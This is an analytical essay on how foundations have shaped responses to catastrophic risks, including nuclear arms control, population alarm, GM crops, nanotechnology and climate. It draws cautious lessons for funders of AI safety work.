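The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, began a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983 under its new president, David Hamburg. Its grants paid for research on arms control and for contacts between Americans and Soviets (Carnegie Corporation, 2012). The MacArthur Foundation funded similar work, including through a $5 million grant in 1989 to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

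By the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, a Harvard team led by Ashton Carter had written a study of what might happen to the roughly 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie and MacArthur had funded the research. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, had visited Gorbachev in Moscow after the failed coup that August and was already trying to send American help. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed a plan to help with the weapons and provide humanitarian aid, but many senators disliked giving foreign aid to an old enemy.

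Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, collects several accounts of what followed.

| Date in 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 November | Nunn and Aspin withdraw their plan |
| 19 November | Hamburg brings Carter and other experts to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter and the senators' staff begin drafting a bill |
| 21 November | Carter briefs 16 senators over breakfast |
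| 22 November | Nunn and Lugar argue for the plan in the Washington Post |
| 25 November | The Senate approves it by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it |

Carter later dated the Senate vote to 28 November, but that was Thanksgiving, so the 25th is much more likely.

The Cato Institute, which criticised the programme, reports that the law let the Pentagon move $400 million of its budget to the work in the first year. By 2009 the programme had helped eliminate 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 long-range missiles and 155 bombers. It is probably the best example of a foundation's quiet support for experts leading to a measurable reduction in a catastrophic danger.

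Several people and organisations claim credit for the programme. Carnegie says it laid the groundwork, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* traces many of the ideas to the foundation's grantees. Nunn told Russia Matters that his thinking grew out of several experiences, including his meeting with Gorbachev. Soviet experts who came to Washington to ask for help also persuaded senators that the matter was urgent.

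Senators rejected the first plan but accepted a similar one less than two weeks later, after hearing Carter. His briefing was only one of several changes. Lugar's support had also made the second plan bipartisan, and it focused more narrowly on weapons. These differences make it hard to isolate the briefing's effect, though some accounts treat the failed plan as a scientific control. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the foundations' research, but almost certainly not as fast. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, so even a few months could have mattered.

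MacArthur's claims go further. Kennette Benedict, who ran its peace and security programme, credits people thinking about disarmament with helping to reduce the number of warheads from 68,000 to about 12,700. The Nunn–Lugar programme's 7,514 warheads account for only about 14% of that reduction. Most of the rest came from treaties and from governments retiring weapons they no longer wanted, and foundations' influence on those decisions is much harder to trace.

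### Public warning and quiet expertise

In these cases, quiet expert work succeeded more clearly than public campaigning, but its goal was also easier to achieve. Carter needed to persuade a few dozen senators to spend a small part of an existing defence budget on weapons whose owners wanted help. The freeze campaigners wanted two hostile superpowers to change their whole approach to nuclear arms, against the American president's wishes.

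The comparison is also biased towards quiet work because people remember Nunn–Lugar for its success. Carnegie had been making grants in the field for eight years by then, and nobody has worked out how many of them achieved nothing. A foundation that copied Carnegie would have to pay experts for years without knowing whether a crisis would ever lead senators to seek their advice.

Public pressure may have made the quiet work possible. If Western peace campaigns influenced Gorbachev, they contributed to the openness that let Soviet experts ask Americans for help with Soviet weapons a few years later. This is speculative, but a funder should be wary of treating public campaigns and quiet work as rivals and crediting all the results to the later one.

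Carter's briefing was also a frightening warning, but he gave it to 16 people instead of 10 million. Briefing a small group suits a problem that a few officials can solve and already partly believe in. When the people in power reject the warning, as Reagan rejected the freeze, experts may need voters' support to make progress. The 2026 Senate hearing on rogue AI was closer to Carter's situation than to Sagan's, because members of both parties already knew the details of the Hugging Face break-in.

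### How MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation started its peace and security programme in 1984 and became one of the field's largest funders, with nearly 2,000 grants that it says total roughly $550 million. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* lists $460 million over three decades, $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and a final $30 million, which add up to $590 million if none of the periods overlap.

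In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would wind down its nuclear programme, and it stopped making nuclear grants after 2023. The programme had become one of the foundation's "big bets", which have a time limit and a review halfway through. The reviewers concluded that it wouldn't reach its ambitious goals in time. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* describes the steps the foundation took to leave responsibly. An evaluation for the foundation shows that the largest share of the final grants, $12.8 million, went as flexible funding to ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on.

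The decision still alarmed grantees. Politico (2021) reported that some organisations depended on MacArthur for a major share of their annual budgets. The Arms Control Association criticised the decision in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, though groups like it had an interest in the grants continuing. The analyst Michael Krepon pointed out that relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing were already bad. In February 2022, a year after the announcement, Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

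The field had long relied on a few donors. Magraw and Ong (2010) found that foundations gave $257 million for peace and security in 2008 and 2009 combined, and that two foundations supplied more than a third of it. Other funders had left before MacArthur did. Ford turned mainly to domestic problems after the Cold War, and JMF closed its disarmament programme in 2001 because it thought a foundation of its size could achieve more for the environment.

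New donors filled part of the gap. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that the field would be about $5 million a year short after 2023. This shortfall was only half of what MacArthur had given each year in its last three years, because Toma counted money from new donors such as Longview Philanthropy. Five months after the estimate, FTX collapsed, which left Longview with far less to give to nuclear work than it had planned.

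MacArthur's reason for leaving the nuclear field is more worrying for AI safety groups than the amount of money involved. The foundation said that progress was too slow for a programme with a time limit. It didn't say that its grantees had done bad work or that nuclear weapons had become safe. A funder could easily reach the same conclusion about work on catastrophic AI risk.

If Good Ventures withdrew, its funding would also be harder to replace than MacArthur's. MacArthur gave less than $20 million a year to nuclear work between 2015 and 2020, about a fiftieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. AI safety groups could reduce the risk by building up reserves and asking large donors to promise several years' notice. MacArthur gave almost three years' notice, and some groups still struggled to replace its funding.

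### John Palfrey's essay on the AI arms race

In an essay on how philanthropy could counter the idea of an AI arms race, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, objects that talk of a race makes governments ask who will win instead of how AI could serve people. He argues that foundations get more done by working together than by competing, and that this could be a model for the great powers.

His main precedents are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose origins he attributes partly to philanthropy, and the Global Methane Hub, which foundations fund to help countries cut methane emissions. He never mentions nuclear weapons or his own foundation's four decades of work on them. The omission is strange in an essay about an arms race. The nuclear record would have made his argument harder to make, because foundations supported cooperation between the superpowers for decades, but that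 cooperation advanced quickly only after Gorbachev came to power.

Palfrey's comparison between foundations and states is also weak. If one foundation drops out of a joint project, the others may lose some money. A country that limits its weapons while a rival secretly builds more could lose a war. Governments therefore need to be able to check that others are keeping their promises, and the goodwill between foundations is a poor guide to how they could do that.

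His claim that countries already cooperate on AI is better supported. The G20 countries adopted common principles in 2019, and in February 2025 MacArthur and other foundations joined governments and companies to launch Current AI, a $400 million organisation for AI in the public interest. But the G20 principles are voluntary and Current AI funds useful projects, so neither would stop a company or a country from building a dangerous system.

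### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Campos and Schiff compare AI safety philanthropy with the nuclear safety community because experts and other elites led both, unlike the mass movements for the climate and for animals. The comparison fits private work best. As with nuclear weapons, officials need technical advice that they can't produce themselves, and scientists from rival countries may be able to discuss dangers that their governments won't raise in public. Like Eaton, a funder today could pay for such meetings, in this case between American and Chinese AI researchers, but ideally without giving interviews about them.

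The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is who owns them. Governments owned every nuclear weapon, so persuading a few officials could be enough. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, and their investors expect a return. This makes AI harder to control in some ways but easier in others. Congress can regulate American companies whenever it has the votes, which it could never do to the Soviet Union.

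Another difference is that everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb could do. Freeze campaigners could show photographs of Hiroshima, and their opponents disputed the policy but not the damage. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction have no such evidence. They are more like Sagan's team, who had to rely on a model of something that had never happened. Sagan's experience is a good reason for them to publish their reasoning before their advertisements, to give a range instead of a single frightening figure, and to say in advance what evidence would make them lower their estimate.

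Nuclear weapons also had no consumer market. Defence contractors profited from making them, but ordinary people lost nothing when the Nunn–Lugar programme paid to dismantle them. Many people use AI at work, and a freeze on its development could deprive them of better tools as well as protect them. Campaigners therefore need to explain which systems they want to restrict and which ones people could keep. Paying the owners to give up AI would also be much harder, because the Soviet successor states wanted help with weapons that were a burden to them, whereas AI companies expect their models to be very profitable.

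AI models are also harder for inspectors to count than missiles or submarines, because anyone who obtains a copy of a model can make another. One of MacArthur's grants may still be a useful precedent. In the late 1980s the foundation paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take measurements jointly with the Soviets. John Holdren, a member of the foundation's board at the time, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip. Advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than copies of a model. Before any government has agreed to a limit, a foundation could pay American and Chinese engineers to test together whether each side can check how the other is using its chips.

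## Philanthropy in the debates on population, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate

In the campaign against population growth, donors paid for both quiet advice to officials and frightening publicity, and much of the harm came through the advice. Judging by the nuclear cases alone, such advice would seem safer than a frightening public campaign.

### The population bomb

In 1954 a fund set up by Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from Dixie paper cups, published a 22-page pamphlet called "The Population Bomb!". Desrochers and Hoffbauer (2009), in *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb*, credit it with introducing the expressions "population bomb" and "population explosion". But Merchant (2022) reports in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography* that the eugenicist Guy Irving Burch, who wanted to keep immigrants out of the United States, used "population explosion"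 in the 1930s, when demographers were more worried about shrinking populations.

Moore's fund reissued the pamphlet every year and distributed more than two million copies, according to a note at the front of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968). The book's title came from Moore's pamphlet. Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, and his wife Anne had wanted to call the book "Population, Resources, and Environment", but their publisher found that ponderous and asked Moore for his title instead, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

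Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's television show more than 20 times, according to the Observer-Reporter's *A long fuse*, and reached far more people than a pamphlet could. Moore also bought newspaper advertisements, some of which claimed in 1969 that aid to Latin America was being wasted because of population growth, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy group. Moore's money helped make the idea familiar, but two bestsellers had made similar arguments in 1948, six years before his pamphlet.

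The forecasts failed badly. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s (Dahl, 2005, *Population Equation*). Famines killed millions in those decades, far fewer than he predicted. In a 1971 speech quoted in *Population decline* (2024), he said that by 2000 Britain would be a group of poor islands with 70 million hungry people. In 2000, Britain had about 59 million people and was one of the richest countries in the world.

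Farming had improved much faster than Ehrlich expected. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations had helped pay for this by funding research on high-yielding wheat and rice, while also funding population control. Ehrlich's warning was not the reason for the new crops, because breeders had developed the most important ones before his book came out.

Some of the estimates behind the alarm were very poorly founded. In a book first published in 1945, Burch and the sociologist Elmer Pendell put the largest population the Earth could support at 2.5 billion, but more than 8 billion people are alive today. Merchant traces the figure to experts who had said that the Earth could provide for the roughly 2.5 billion people then alive if they shared its resources better. Burch and Pendell turned that number into a maximum.

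Many demographers knew that public warnings about overpopulation were too simple. In 1968 Ansley Coale told the Population Association of America that even a much smaller population could poison its air and water if nobody regulated pollution. But according to *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* (Merchant and Grace, 2024), demographers rarely objected in public because fear of overpopulation won support for their programmes. That fear also brought them a great deal of research money.

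Merchant and Grace think the alarm was rooted in eugenics and racism. The historian who wrote the Observer-Reporter article thinks Ehrlich's warnings deserve to be reconsidered more calmly, but suspects that his book harmed the cause it was meant to help. Whatever the motives behind the alarm, experts had a financial reason not to correct exaggerations. AI safety researchers could have the same reason, since some of their donors also pay for public warnings. A funder could reduce the problem by paying a few respected sceptics to check what its grantees tell the public, and by publishing their criticisms.

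### Foundations and sterilisation in India

John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council, a research and advisory organisation, in 1952. According to Harkavy's *The Population Movement Flourishes*, the Ford Foundation gave it large grants in 1954 and 1957, although the officers responsible apparently didn't find the subject memorable.

Ford soon took the subject much more seriously in India. In 1955 Douglas Ensminger, who ran Ford's Delhi office, won over the health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, a follower of Gandhi who was uneasy about birth control. Before they met, Rockefeller had promised Ensminger that he would pay personally for two American experts, so that they wouldn't appear to represent either foundation. Ensminger therefore had them ready when Kaur asked for expert advice. They recommended a semi-independent family planning body, and the government set one up the next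 year. The historian Gyan Prakash gives the fullest account in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*.

In an early experiment in Khanna, in northern India, researchers backed by the Rockefeller Foundation gave contraceptives to one group of villagers and none to another. After five years, the women who had received contraceptives had the higher birth rate, according to the History News Network's *Matthew Connelly*. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the experiment didn't show that contraceptives raise birth rates, but it should have made the donors cautious about assuming that supplying them would be enough to lower birth rates.

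Ford gave India's health ministry $300,000 in 1959 and later approved another $5 million. In 1965 a Population Council staff member reported hearing several Indians say that their government did whatever Ford told it to on family planning. This is hearsay, but Ford did have consultants inside the ministry and about 250 professional, technical and administrative staff in the country.

In 1966 the Indian government began paying for sterilisations and intrauterine devices (IUDs), as the Ford Foundation, the Population Council and the World Bank had recommended. States received 30 rupees for each vasectomy and could decide how much of it went to the patient. In Bihar, about 100,000 people came forward in the first year and 200,000 in the second. Most of those in the second year came for sterilisation, which paid more. Prakash thinks the main reason was a famine. People who are starving may have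 little choice but to accept such a payment.

A 1970 Ford report went further and raised the possibility of compulsory sterilisation. It conceded that such measures might seem "harsh or punitive" but suggested that the urgency of the problem could justify them.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay then led a campaign in which officials pressed poor people into sterilisation and doctors operated on millions. The New York Sun's *Birth Control* calls this one of the vilest episodes in independent India's history.

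Foundations share the blame with others. Indian economists and politicians had wanted to limit births since the 1930s, and the country's first five-year plan included population control before Ensminger met Kaur. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson made shipments of American wheat conditional on faster family planning, according to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*. Ensminger had left five years before the emergency. According to the University of Chicago's summary of Matthew Connelly's history of the movement, the movement "culminated" in India's sterilisation camps and China's one-child policy, but that word makes the outcome sound more inevitable than it was. In 1967, for instance, India's cabinet rejected a minister's plan to make sterilisation compulsory for men with more than three children.

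Prakash's evidence supports the narrower charge that foundations helped to build a programme of targets, payments and mobile camps aimed at poor people who had little say in it, which Sanjay Gandhi could then expand by force. The programme also did good, because some Indians wanted contraceptives and benefited from getting them.

Ehrlich's book came out two years after the payments began, so it can't have caused them. Donors influenced sterilisation more directly through private advice to officials than through public warnings. The warnings still mattered, because people who believe that hundreds of millions are about to starve will find it easier to excuse coercion. A foundation that warns of an AI catastrophe should therefore ask what a frightened government might do, such as spying on researchers or giving one company a monopoly, and say in advance which measures it would oppose.

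### Terminator seeds

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers who grew such crops would have to buy new seed every year. The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), a small campaign group based in Canada, named the invention "terminator" technology, and the name spread around the world. Monsanto, then the best-known company in genetically modified (GM) crops, was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land.

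The warning was partly accurate. The patent did describe sterile seeds, and poor farmers who saved seed from their harvest had reason to object. But no company was selling the seeds yet, and many farmers already bought new hybrid seed each year because saved hybrid seed grows unevenly. Some opponents also feared that sterility would spread from field to field. Pollen could have made some of a neighbour's seed sterile, but the trait couldn't have spread for long because sterile seeds don't grow.

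The Rockefeller Foundation had spent years funding biotechnology for rice, and its president, the ecologist Gordon Conway, supported GM crops. In a June 1999 speech to Monsanto's board, he asked the company to give up terminator technology, which makes a crop's seeds sterile, and to accept labels on GM food. That October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in an open letter to Conway that the company would not commercialise sterile seeds, and no company has sold them since.

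Conway probably made it easier for Monsanto to back down, because a critic who wanted GM crops to succeed was hard to dismiss as an enemy of science. But Monsanto was also giving up a technology it had never sold, and it was under pressure from others. RAFI had been campaigning against the technology for more than a year, an international network of crop research centres had refused to use it, and European shoppers were turning against GM food.

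Supporters of biotechnology accuse campaigners of delaying useful crops, usually citing golden rice, which Rockefeller also helped to fund. Scientists engineered the rice to contain a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, which many poor children lack. They announced it in 2000, but the Philippines didn't approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court there halted its cultivation in 2024 after Greenpeace and other opponents challenged it. If the rice works as intended, each year of delay may have led to deaths.

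Opponents caused only some of that delay. The first version contained too little of the substance, and a later one gave disappointing harvests in trials. The campaign against terminator seeds was not responsible for the harm from the delay, since it concerned a different invention, but it may have done harm of its own. Sterile seeds could have helped to stop engineered genes from spreading to other plants, which critics of GM crops also feared.

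### Two neutral forums

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American philanthropy, tried to inform these debates without taking a side. It launched the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology in 2001. In 2005, it launched the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies with the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance.

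The biotechnology initiative published reports on regulation and ran opinion polls, which found that most Americans knew little about GM food. It also brought together companies, farmers, and environmental and consumer groups, who talked for about two years but could not agree on how to regulate GM crops. The initiative closed in 2007.

The nanotechnology project compiled a public list of consumer products that their makers said contained nanomaterials. The list grew from about 200 products in 2006 to more than 1,600 by 2013, and researchers and journalists relied on it because nobody else had a comparable one. The project hadn't tested the products, so a maker's false claim could put a product on the list or keep it off. The project's staff also told Congress that the government was spending too little on research into the risks. It is hard to connect a particular law to either forum.

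Neutral information can also divide people. The nanotechnology project helped to pay for an experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and others, in which some Americans read a balanced account of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology. Readers who valued free enterprise tended to become more favourable to the technology, while those who worried about inequality tended to become less favourable. People who hadn't read the account showed no such split. A funder therefore can't assume that balanced information about AI will reduce political disagreement. It may still be worth providing, because a person who disagrees for a considered reason is better informed than one who has never heard of the subject.

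A public list of AI incidents, or of the safety tests companies have run, could be as useful as the list of nanotechnology products. It would be more useful if outsiders checked the entries.

### How foundations have helped new fields to grow

The year after Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, its researcher Muehlhauser (2017) looked for precedents in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He found that the obvious methods for building a field, such as conferences, fellowships and university centres, often work. He studied bioethics most thoroughly and warned that his impressions of the other fields were more likely to be wrong.

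American doctors had long held authority over medical ethics but paid it little attention. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second at Georgetown University in 1971. Philosophers and theologians worked there on questions raised by new treatments such as heart transplants. When commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they could call on these scholars.

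In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them. People still dispute whether bioethics made medicine better.

Philanthropic money gave bioethicists so much influence in the United States partly because American doctors in the 1960s were not keen to define medical ethics themselves. In Britain and the Netherlands, where medical organisations kept control of medical ethics, bioethicists had much less influence. AI safety funders are somewhere between these two situations, because many governments lack their own expertise but AI companies are keen to define what counts as safe AI.

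Molecular nanotechnology was a failure by comparison. Its advocates, led by the engineer Eric Drexler, imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. They wrote for the public from the mid-1980s, before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of chemists. Chemists resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought Drexler's followers a lot of money. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology, it largely left Drexler out and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science.

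Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and thinks early publicity may have held back both fields. He also gives a simpler explanation, that their central claims may not have been feasible. The history of AI safety is some evidence for this. Its founders also wrote for a general audience before they had much technical work to show, and some AI researchers resented them, but the field grew quickly once AI improved.

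Two of his other cases concern funders' interests. The movement for free markets and smaller government spent decades training academics and waiting for a crisis, and got its chance when economies struggled in the 1970s. AI safety funders could be as patient, but they would lack the movement's main advantage, which was that its policies tended to make its rich backers richer. Many AI safety policies would instead cost the richest companies money.

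The conservative legal movement's first law firms in the United States were close to local business donors, who tended to abandon free-market principles when government help suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a critical report for the Scaife Foundation, one of the movement's funders, advising the movement to depend less on business and compete for talented law students. Several foundations moved their money accordingly, and the movement did much better. AI safety funders could commission the same kind of criticism, preferably from someone who isn't seeking a grant.

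### The climate workshops and the IPCC

In his essay on AI, Palfrey says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, was "born from a coalition of philanthropic and state support". The order of events is hard to reconcile with the claim that philanthropic support helped create the IPCC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agree that the world faces unprecedented warming and call for work on policy |
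| December 1985 | The Rockefeller Brothers Fund approves $100,000 for climate work, including meetings |
| July 1986 | Two UN agencies and an international science council set up a six-member advisory group |
| 1986 | US agencies agree to propose a scientific assessment run by governments |
| June 1987 | The World Meteorological Organization's executive council asks for such a body |
| September to November 1987 | Scientists and officials attend workshops in Villach and Bellagio, Italy, with foundation money |
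| November 1988 | The IPCC meets for the first time |

Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, concludes from this sequence that the 1987 workshops "clearly had no role" in the decision to create the IPCC. He had worked for the IPCC, but readers can check the dates without relying on his judgement.

He gives much of the credit to Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, who had just helped negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. Tolba wrote to the US secretary of state, and American agencies disagreed about how to answer. The Department of Energy wanted government experts involved. The White House thought that the evidence was too weak to justify expensive action and that further study would buy time. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty. All of them could accept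 an assessment by governments. The physicist Michael Oppenheimer, who attended the workshops, later wrote for the Environmental Defense Fund that the IPCC resulted partly from a miscalculation by the Reagan administration.

In 1989, however, Oppenheimer had told a simpler story, in which the Bellagio workshop led to a conference in Toronto that helped bring about the IPCC. A timeline from Open Philanthropy also presents the IPCC as the culmination of a series of meetings that began in 1985. Such a list is accurate, but readers can easily assume that each meeting caused the next.

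The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's own history of the project claims too much. *Beijer Institute*, its page about the Swedish institute that received the money, says the project expanded to include the creation of the advisory group, but the International Science Council traces that group to the recommendations of the 1985 meeting, which UN agencies had organised. The page also says the project made significant contributions to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, before the first workshop opened. The project's earlier work might have helped, but the page doesn't explain how.

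Foundation money did make a difference to the advisory group, which had no budget. Gordon Goodman, a member of the group who ran the Beijer Institute, used the grants to hold the workshops. Participants proposed limits on how fast the temperature and the sea should rise, and a later working group considered limiting total warming to 1°C or 2°C. The European Union adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, and it later became the best-known target in climate policy. The workshops weren't the only source of that number, but if they helped establish it, small grants had a large effect.

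Agrawala is less impressed by the limits, and argues that the evidence didn't support one threshold for the whole world and that scientists weren't qualified to decide how much warming society should tolerate. Foundations that help set limits on AI risk will meet the same objection. They can pay researchers to estimate how dangerous a model is, but a government has a much better claim to decide how much danger is acceptable.

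Palfrey is therefore right that governments and foundations both supported climate science in the 1980s, but wrong to suggest that foundations helped create the IPCC. The IPCC is a better precedent for having governments study a problem together, a strategy that gives foundations less credit. Governments that disagreed about climate change could still agree to study it, and the chair of the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty thought that educating officials through the IPCC had made them more willing to negotiate.

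### Why famous successes mislead

Muehlhauser chose fields that resembled AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in 2016 and that had left good sources. Both criteria are sensible given limited time, but they affect the result. Historians are drawn to successful fields, while a field that died early may leave few records. Even the failed fields he studied were famous enough for people to have written about them.

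Muehlhauser's finding that the obvious methods of building a field, such as workshops and fellowships, often work shows that they can succeed, but a donor can't get a success rate from it. If foundations paid for workshops and fellowships in 100 young fields and ten flourished, a historian who studied only those ten would find workshops in all of them and might conclude that workshops make fields grow, even though the 90 fields that failed had workshops too.

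Books about philanthropy make the problem worse. Open Philanthropy studied a casebook of "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900, which by design contains no ordinary failures. Palfrey's precedents are also all successes. Choosing cases for their similarity to AI has a different weakness, which is that the writer decides which similarities matter. Campos and Schiff looked for other fields led by experts, so they chose the early open-source internet community as well as nuclear safety. A writer more interested in who profits might choose tobacco or oil.

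A researcher could write a fairer history by using a foundation's old annual report to list every programme it began in one year, such as the Ford Foundation's in 1959, and finding out what had become of each one 30 years later. The Ford list would include the grant for family planning in India as well as programmes that are now forgotten. The researcher should define success before looking at the results, because people can usually find some other benefit in a grant that failed at its first aim.

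The four cases of population, terminator seeds, the neutral forums and climate had different outcomes, and together they show several ways a donor can help or do harm. Four cases are too few to show how common each way is.

| Message | Donor's role | Accuracy of the warning | Result | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth will bring mass starvation | Moore paid for publicity. Ford and Rockefeller paid for research and advised governments | Poor. The predicted famines didn't come | Governments adopted population programmes | Contributed to coercive sterilisation in India |
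| Terminator seeds will make farmers dependent on companies | Rockefeller's president pressed Monsanto to give them up | Partly right, with some exaggeration | Monsanto promised not to sell them | Little that is clear. The wider campaign against GM crops delayed golden rice |
| GM food and nanotechnology need an informed debate | Pew paid for forums that took no side | They gave no single warning. The product list relied on makers' claims | Widely used data, but no agreement on GM rules | None known, though balanced information divided readers in one experiment |
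| Greenhouse gases will warm the planet | Rockefeller Brothers Fund and others paid for workshops | Right about warming. The proposed limits were partly value judgements | Helped to establish temperature targets, but didn't create the IPCC | None known |
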